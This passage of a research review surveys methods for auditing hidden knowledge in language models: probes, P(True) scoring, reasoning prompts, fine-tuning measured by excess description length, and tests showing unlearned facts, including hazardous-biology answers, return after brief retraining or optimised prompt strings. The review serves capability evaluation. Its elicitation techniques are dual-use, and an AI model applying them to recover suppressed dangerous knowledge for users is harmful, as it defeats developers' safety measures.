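The researchers trained the probe, but not the external scores, on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and used about 200 more to choose the layer. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the probe couldn't memorise the answers, but it could learn what correct answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like. All the correct answers in training matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. The correct answers added to the test also had the dataset's wording. A probe that had partly learned to recognise well-formed names would therefore have an advantage, and the main comparison includes no text-only classifier to check for this.

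The training data also strengthens the study's evidence, because every correct answer in it was the model's own first choice. A probe that had only learned which answers the model is likely to give would have ranked the never-generated ones low.

The definition also requires more than any experiment can test. The probe must beat every possible external score, but the researchers compared it with three, after early tests in which asking the models to state their confidence worked poorly. The definition averages over all phrasings of a question, but they used one because of the cost. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap between the probe and the external scores.

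Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were false. The researchers then computed the margin

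$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

where $z$ is the logit of each answer. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones (an AUC of 0.887), but every margin was above zero, so the model always said "YES". Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe had an AUC of 0.964, which is 0.076 better than the margin. For the 8B model in the same family, the probe's lead was only 0.008.

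This explanation doesn't directly apply to *Inside-Out*. Subtracting a constant from every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, so a badly placed threshold can't lower $K$. The puzzles also test logic rather than recall of facts. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest gap in *Inside-Out*, is bigger than any model Villuri and colleagues tested, so the gap doesn't reliably disappear at that size.

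Their results on text the models wrote themselves are a more serious challenge. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For the 4B model, with strict marking, the simple features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. A short name contains fewer such clues than a full sentence, but the result is still a good reason to compare probes with a text-only classifier.

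Another check is to train the probe on a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. They attribute this to models succeeding and failing on the same questions, which happened about 80% of the time for facts. Where two models differed, using a model's own activations improved predictions by about 5% on facts and not at all on mathematics. A probe that predicts errors may therefore mostly detect which questions are hard. *Inside-Out* is less affected by this problem because it ranks answers to the same question.

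Activations may not represent correctness at all. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper notes that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that false answers based on learned associations can arise through nearly the same internal steps as true ones. A probe may therefore detect that a model is recalling something, but not whether it is true.

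Some of the evidence for a gap rests on weaker comparisons than the one in *Inside-Out*. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes picked the correct option more often than the models did, but it did not compare the probes with P(True). In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the difference between activations for correct and wrong answers to just 50 questions. Ranking options along that direction raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on a science test from 48% to 80%, but the 48% comes from length-normalised probability, which did worse than P(True) throughout *Inside-Out*. When they used the direction to choose among answers that a model had written freely to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, though picking a correct answer whenever there was one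 would have given 46.7%.

A model can fail to state a fact because the fact was not in its training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could check this because they used OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. On multiple-choice questions about things that the training data mention exactly once, the 7B model chose correctly 53.6% of the time, while a linear probe scored 84.3% at separating correct from incorrect answers. The 32B model chose correctly 68.2% of the time, and the probe still scored 84.3%. Accuracy and separability are different quantities, and Ye and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. But accuracy rose with model size while separability did not, which suggests that larger models express more of what they have stored. On events from after the training data ended, the 7B probe scored only 61% to 64%, which suggests that the probe's score depends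 on what the model learned. But the researchers had removed events that the models could answer questions about, so that test set was unusually hard.

### The right prompt can bring a fact out

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looked for stored facts without using activations, which allowed it to include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 among its 13 models. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

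The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning let models built for it recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise missed. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems to exist only in the activations. Their test may somewhat overstate how much models store, because a passage of around 100 words can also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

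*Inside-Out* used prompts that instructed the models to return only the answer, which left no room for reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three larger models and drew up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Even replacing the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the dataset behind *Inside-Out*, from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the models recalled related facts along the way. So even if a model fails a thousand times with a prompt that allows only an answer, an outsider may still be able to get the correct answer by letting it reason.

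A model that repeatedly fails to name a word may name it when given the first letter. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked models to name words from their definitions. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across the English words that models had missed 21 times, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again, and giving a wrong letter lowered it. The experiment could not rule out that the models inferred the words from the letter and the definition instead of retrieving them.

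### What each auditor can conclude

A model may know a fact even if it repeatedly answers wrong. An auditor who sees only text should let the model reason, ask from several directions and supply related context before concluding that the model lacks the fact. Worked examples can help too. Four of them raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic puzzles from 50% to 81%, as much as the fitted threshold did. The auditor can also offer the correct answer among several options, but a model can infer the right choice without knowing the fact. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a wrong one that fitted the definition, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time.

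Asking a model what it knows is less dependable. In the word-naming study, models' stated confidence revealed failures no better than chance. In *LUMOS*, the 7B model judged its own answers correctly only 28% of the time on academic topics from its training data, though the 32B model did so 84% of the time.

Token probabilities let an auditor score answers that the model never gives. The auditor supplies candidate answers, asks the model to check each one and compares the values of P(True). A fixed cutoff of one half could hide a good ranking, as it did with the logic puzzles. In some models, this method finds much of what a probe would, but the 57% gap for Gemma means that an auditor can't rely on it.

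An auditor with access to a model's activations can train a probe to look for knowledge that the model's answers don't show, given labelled questions of the same kind and format. The probe can test whether the activations favour a known step of a dangerous procedure over plausible wrong ones, but it can't produce a step the auditor doesn't already have. Before calling the knowledge hidden, the auditor has to show that P(True), a classifier that reads only the text, and a prompt that allows reasoning all fail to find it.

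## Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or put it there?

Unlike a probe, which can rank candidate answers, fine-tuning can make a model produce one. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 400 pairs of shapes, the models classified the relations almost as well as the probes had. An auditor who sees such an improvement still has to find out whether the model already had the ability and only learned to show it, which researchers call elicitation, or learned the ability from the training examples, which they call teaching.

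### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts. For each example, the software computes the loss, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised $p$. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, including all eight billion in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

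LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + AB$$

where $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is called the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 contain 65,536 between them.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI lab Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. It learned less efficiently on datasets that exceeded the capacity of its added weights, but audits rarely involve enough data for this to matter.

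Suppose a model answers 30% of an auditor's questions about toxins correctly, and 70% after fine-tuning on 1,000 similar questions. The model may have already known the answers and stopped withholding them. It may also have learned facts from the training questions that the test asks about, or picked up the answer format or the kinds of wrong option that the test's writers tend to use. The higher score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Hewitt and Liang raised the same doubt about probes, and it is more serious here because fine-tuning trains many more weights. A linear probe on one layer typically has several thousand, while even a rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million.

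### Counting the bits

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training data. They argue that the difference between revealing an ability and adding one matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, while adding a new one takes more information.

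The measure builds on the coding game that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that Alice and Bob now train identical copies of a language model. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of sending all $n$ answers, minus what $n$ new answers would cost with the fully trained model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $\ell$ is the loss on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$ before the model trains on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on unseen examples.

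In a hypothetical case, two models each train on 100 examples. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits per answer and finish at 0.2, so an auditor who tests them only before and after training sees the same improvement. But model A's loss drops to 0.2 after the first example, while model B's falls evenly over all 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed loss before training on each example | 2.0 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 | 100 × 1.1 = 110 |
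| 100 × final test loss | 20 | 20 |
| EDL in bits | 1.8 | about 90 |

With 1.8 bits, Alice can specify one of three or four options, but she can't convey a skill. Model A must have had most of the ability already, and the first example showed which task the auditor meant. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem" until an example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Model B kept gaining useful information from further examples, as one would expect if the task has many separate parts and the model has to see examples of each before it can do the whole task.

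Repeating the measurement with more data helps to show whether fine-tuning revealed knowledge or added it. Model A has nothing left to learn after its first example, so its EDL per example falls from 0.018 bits with 100 examples to 0.0018 bits with 1,000. When a model learns something new, EDL per example may rise at first.

No fixed cutoff separates elicitation from teaching, and the result depends on how the auditor trains the model. If model A had needed 50 examples before its loss dropped, perhaps because the auditor made the training steps too small, its EDL would also have been 90 bits (50 × 1.8). Learning an answer format can also add a burst of bits at the start, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

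A low EDL can mislead too. Training on random labels gives an EDL of about zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new examples. A low EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the test score rose substantially. EDL can also be low when the model learns something new but simple, such as a made-up code word for "yes", because this takes very little data. And an ability that matters in only 1% of test questions barely affects the measurement, since saving one bit on each of them lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. The analysis so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which every example comes with its correct answer.

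The best evidence for the measure comes from a test in which the researchers controlled what the model knew. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before fine-tuning it on a task that required the skill. Fine-tuning on the task then showed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) tested the measure across several model families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough.

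### Training only a few numbers

An auditor can also limit what training can teach a model by limiting how many parameters (individual weights) it changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes training a few randomly chosen parameters and measuring how much of the gain from full fine-tuning this recovers. If a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a score of 50% recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of parameters grew, across tasks, model sizes and model families.

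At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text, so training can't have stored much new knowledge in them. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because 10,000 parameters hold 20,000 bytes, enough for several pages of facts.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. They changed each weight matrix according to

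$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ itself and describe its main directions. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 120 it reached 95%.

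These results come from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward separates what matters from what doesn't, while training on written solutions also pushes the model to store many irrelevant details. However, the training method alone doesn't show whether an ability is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good written examples can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own, and that reinforcement learning may only amplify those it already had.

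Part of the jump from 76% to 91% may be due to how the test was set up. In a second comparison using a different training framework, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. But it also raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. A method for solving such problems doesn't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

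*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a target score. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to do well at mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some intermediate versions of the models, strong performance was possible but required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After later training, it required less than a kilobyte. On this view, training can shorten the program needed to reach an ability the model already has.

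### Rewards that carry no answers

Another control is to remove the correct answers from the training signal. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, rewarded a model's attempts at random. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also released copies saved at different points in its training. If such a copy improves under random rewards, it can't have learned from the rewards which answers were right.

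Two of the copies started with the same score, 3.5%, on computer-generated arithmetic problems. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

With random rewards, copies of the model saved during the main part of training improved little. Copies from a later stage, which used more carefully selected data, sometimes improved a great deal. One copy's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run, even though the researchers had replaced each training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. The instruction seems to have brought out mathematical behaviour that the random rewards then strengthened.

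The large gains came from the best of many runs, and average gains were much smaller. Using an answer key to pick the best of 32 runs reintroduces at most five bits of information about the correct answers. In another experiment, one copy went from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 percentage points. A large gain under random rewards is therefore good evidence of elicitation, but a failed run is weak evidence about what the model can do.

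### Facts the model half knew

Many audit questions concern individual facts rather than general skills such as arithmetic. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model for each code 50 times and counted a fact as latent, or half known, if at least one reply was correct.

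| | Half known | No sign of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of passes through the data before the model gave the right code | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Share learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The model needed only one pass on average to learn the half-known facts it had got right in at least 10% of samples. The head start remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature.

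Fast learning makes it more likely that the model already knew a fact, but an auditor can't treat it as proof, because the model also learned more than two thirds of the codes it had shown no sign of knowing. Its overall score rose from 2.8% to 71.9%, and most of that rise probably came from teaching the model new codes.

The researchers also trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 400 others. It gave the right code at some point during training for only 5.8% of the held-out terms it had got wrong before. It was more likely to do this for terms it had half known. The model was also more likely to start getting a code it had known wrong if the term was held out than if it was trained on, so fine-tuning can hide knowledge as well as reveal it.

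### Train on some facts, test on others

The cleanest way to check whether fine-tuning taught a model the facts it states is to test it on facts held out of the fine-tuning data, provided that no fact helps in guessing another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied this test to unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget. Earlier researchers had retrained a model on the facts it was meant to forget and measured how quickly they came back, but nobody knew how quickly a model with no trace of those facts would learn them.

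Deeb and Roger instead divided the facts to be unlearned into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$. They applied unlearning to both sets, then fine-tuned the model on $T$ and tested it on $V$. If unlearning had removed the facts, learning the year of one event should not restore the year of another. If it had only trained the model not to give years, fine-tuning on some of them might lead the model to give the others correctly too.

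They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. For each method they computed

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For facts from the model's original training, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 52.8%, the rate is 88%, but it drops to about 79% if the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores. Even so, the methods had hidden much more knowledge than they had removed.

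Two further experiments, in which the researchers knew whether the model already had the facts, support this reading. In the first, they invented names and birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and fine-tuned it on $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ was at most 31.2%, so the training taught it little or nothing about the held-out people. In the second, they trained only the first half of a model's layers to store the birth years, then only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy on the suppressed facts was 35%, and training on $T$ brought it back to 83%.

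The test is less reliable when it finds nothing. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. These methods may have removed the birthdays, which the model had learned only recently and perhaps superficially. Deeb and Roger also note that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit skills like programming, which researchers can't easily divide into independent facts.

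### When the test teaches the answers

Fine-tuning a model on some questions can raise its accuracy on held-out questions even if it never knew the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on multiple-choice questions about some of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a standard unlearning dataset. Its accuracy on questions about other TOFU authors rose substantially. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it can't have known any of these authors beforehand. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option. The same gain in a model that had supposedly forgotten the authors would have looked like recovered knowledge.

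The result can also depend on how answers are scored. For some unlearned models, fine-tuning restored accuracy on hazardous-biology questions when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text.

Even a prompt can supply answers. Earlier researchers had used an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers would take about 1,430. The string therefore had room for the answers, but the calculation doesn't show that it contained them. They also optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test. That string raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not memorised the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%.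 They recommend that evaluators set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add.

Exact recall is stronger evidence that a model kept a fact than a correct multiple-choice answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether two kinds of further training brought back their full names, counting only exact matches. One kind used other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same words as the test. The similarly worded questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names, although they contained none of them. With one unlearning method, questions about the forgotten authors restored no names, while a few steps of training on the similarly worded questions restored some.

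An auditor who trains on the right topic but in the wrong form could therefore miss knowledge the model still has. Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning on varied paraphrases makes the names much harder to recover. The model may have lost them, or recovering them may now take a different kind of training.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines why unrelated training can restore knowledge erased from a model. Across its experiments, further training moved the weights almost directly back along the path the erasure had taken, which suggests that the erasure left the knowledge partly in place.

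The strictest test is to give the same further training to a model that never had the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and finds that the comparison model recovers facts too. Only the difference between the two models' gains is evidence that knowledge was still there. If held-out accuracy rises from 30% to 70% in the unlearned model and from 30% to 45% in the comparison model, that difference is 25 of the unlearned model's 40 percentage points.

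An auditor of a deployed model rarely has such a comparison model, because making one would mean repeating the original training without the facts in question. A similar model released before the facts became public can be used instead, as Phi-1.5 was for TOFU, but it may also learn more or less readily than the deployed model.

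## When do a frozen probe and full fine-tuning agree?

An auditor with internal access can train a linear probe on the frozen model, fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples, and compare their scores on new examples. If the scores are close, fine-tuning added little to what the probe could already extract. If the fine-tuned copy scores much higher, it may have used knowledge the probe couldn't extract, or it may have learned the task from the fine-tuning examples.

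### Measuring the gap

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, express this comparison as a single number:

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $F_{\text{frozen}}$ is the probe's score, $F_{\text{tuned}}$ is the score after full fine-tuning, and $F_{\text{random}}$ is the score of the same probe on a network with random weights. $E$ is 1 when the probe does as well as the fine-tuned model, and 0 when it does no better than it would on the random network.

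The researchers trained four small language models on Wikipedia articles and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Given the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", a model has to mark the words "the dog". The F1 score measures how well the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

| Parameters | Random network | Frozen model | Fully fine-tuned | $E$ |
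|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The ratio falls with model size, but the larger models don't encode less. The frozen model's lead over the random network grew from 12 to 19 points, and the ratio fell because the further gain from fine-tuning grew faster, from 8 to 21 points.

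Training could still adjust the vectors that represent the input tokens in the frozen models, because the marker between the question and the sentence was used in a way the models had never seen. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze all of these vectors except the marker's, the largest model beat the random network by only 3.6 points, and the two smallest had no significant lead. With these figures, $E$ for the largest model drops from 0.47 to about 0.10. The definition of "frozen" affected the result more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

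The ratio also depends on how much data each method gets. On the engineering drawings that Liang and colleagues studied, it would be slightly above 1, because probes trained on thousands of pairs scored a little higher than models fine-tuned on 400.

An older approach treats a model's answers before fine-tuning as a lower bound on its knowledge and its answers after fine-tuning as an upper bound. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used these bounds for six language models and also tested linear probes. In one task, a model had to pick the entity most like Inter Milan from 21 candidates, and the right answer was another football club, Pohang Steelers. For five of the six models, the probe did worse on this task than the model did before fine-tuning. With T5, the probe scored 4.9%, about the same as guessing, while the model scored 15.2% before fine-tuning.

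A fine-tuned score is also an unreliable upper bound on what a model knows. In another test, a model had to judge a property correctly for every concept in a chain such as horse, mammal and animal. Four of the six models did worse after fine-tuning than before. The test had only 102 chains, so each difference amounts to a few chains.

### Facts a model can build on

A text may describe Mary's French childhood, schools and books without mentioning her native language. A model that can build on these facts will infer that the language is French. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call a fact active if it helps the model learn something new in this way, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in the task at hand.

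To tell the two apart, they start from a relation the model already knows, such as the continent of each place. They replace each continent with a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. Then they fine-tune all of the model's weights on sentences about some of the places, such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", set in an imaginary novel. The training text never mentions continents. They then test the model on the held-out places. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" should also choose "crab" for Munich only if it can use the fact that both cities are in Europe.

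Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could predict the continent from the model's activations at the last token of the place name. They scored the probe on places that were not in its training data and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common continent. The probe used only 16 numbers per place and the same settings for every model and relation, which left it little room to memorise answers.

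They did this for 70 relations in each of 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model learned its training examples perfectly, but some relations generalised to held-out subjects much better than others. The table gives the correlation with this generalisation across the 70 relations, as a range over the 11 models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with generalisation |
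|---|---|
| How well the probe reads the relation | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| The same, holding recall constant | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| The same, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| How well the model recalls the relation | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| The same, holding the probe's score constant | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large body of training text. A probe was a better predictor of what the model could build on than the model's own answers were. In a test on one model, replacing the animals with labels from 13 other categories left the correlation between 0.91 and 0.93.

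The models' mistakes also tended to follow the probe. If a model chose "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers. 21.5% of errors matched one of the probe's top three, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. 11.5% matched one of the three answers the model had ranked highest before fine-tuning, compared with 7.3% when shuffled. Most of the errors therefore have some other explanation.

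This is the best evidence that the two methods agree, and it covers many relations and several model families. But it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether making a relation easier or harder to read changes generalisation. Every relation also had at least five possible answers and 25 training subjects, which an auditor looking for a rare secret may not have.

The test is also harder than most audits, because the model has to attach an arbitrary label to a fact. An auditor usually fine-tunes a model to give the real answer, as Deeb and Roger did with the dates of events. A test like theirs might still recover a fact that is inert in the relabelling test.

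### Facts that both methods miss

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already linked readability to fine-tuning in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

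When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. Yet after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Larger models, up to 682 million parameters, and many fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem. Variety in the original training data did:

| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
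|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Probes showed why the results differed. With one biography per person, a probe on activations early in the text identified the employer about 2% of the time, while a probe at the token just before the employer's name was nearly 100% accurate. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text (born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT) rather than to the person, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply that text. With five varied biographies per person, a probe could identify the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

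The birth date was a partial exception. It always came straight after the name, and the fine-tuned model gave it correctly for 33% of the people. A probe could recover it perfectly from the biography's opening words, so the probe found much more than fine-tuning could extract.

For the other facts, the two methods agree, but an auditor could wrongly conclude from both that the model doesn't know them. A probe at the person's name finds no employer and the fine-tuned model can't give one, although the model will write the right employer when given the start of the biography. The auditor should therefore also test the model with text that might have surrounded the fact in its training data, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages.

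The problem is probably less severe in ordinary language models, because their training data describe many things in many ways. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, giving some people varied biographies also made it much easier to extract facts about people with only one biography. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also helped, and the model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, with just one biography per person. Both methods are still most likely to miss facts that appear rarely and always in the same words, as a secret code or an obscure procedure might.

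### Behaviour can change long before the activations do

Developers also use fine-tuning to train unwanted behaviour out of a model, and afterwards a probe may still detect something that the model no longer shows. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied how long this lasts. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. Then they fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the expansions.

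The models soon stopped producing the other half of the expansions. But when a dropped expansion appeared in the input, they kept treating it like its synonyms for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that time, a linear probe trained only on the retained expansions also worked on the dropped ones.

Learning rates helped to show why the two changes take such different times. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, $t$ steps of size $\eta$ move it by about $\eta t$. If the updates are random noise, they partly cancel out and the total grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To move a weight by a distance $d$ therefore takes

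$$t \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \quad \text{(steady push)} \qquad\qquad t \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2 \quad \text{(noise)}$$

When the learning rate is cut to a tenth, a steady push takes 10 times as long to produce the same change, and random noise takes 100 times as long. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the time to lose the behaviour scaled as expected for a steady push, while the time to lose the underlying representations scaled as expected for noise. Fine-tuning therefore removed the behaviour directly, and the representations degraded through accumulated noise.

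The researchers found a similar pattern in natural language. They trained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. If French returned to the training data before then, the model recovered it immediately, but afterwards it recovered much less readily. English and Turkish gave similar results. In two larger models that write computer code, Luo and colleagues found the separation only in limited cases, so it may not hold for every behaviour or for models as large as those companies deploy.

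This is one explanation for why Deeb and Roger could recover so much supposedly unlearned knowledge. It also suggests that a probe and brief retraining work best soon after a developer has suppressed a behaviour. After very long fine-tuning, both may fail because the representations are gone.

However, the speed of relearning depends on more than what the model retains. In the artificial language, relearning began to take longer while the probe's accuracy was still near 100%, because continued fine-tuning kept making the dropped expansions less probable and retraining had to undo this first.

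### Fine-tuning can distort what it measures

Fine-tuning a model can damage the representations an auditor wants to test. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing in image models on ten pairs of datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the training data (85% to 83%), but linear probing was more accurate on different kinds of image, such as sketches instead of photographs (66% to 59%).

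A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_1 + x_2$, and a model computes

$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

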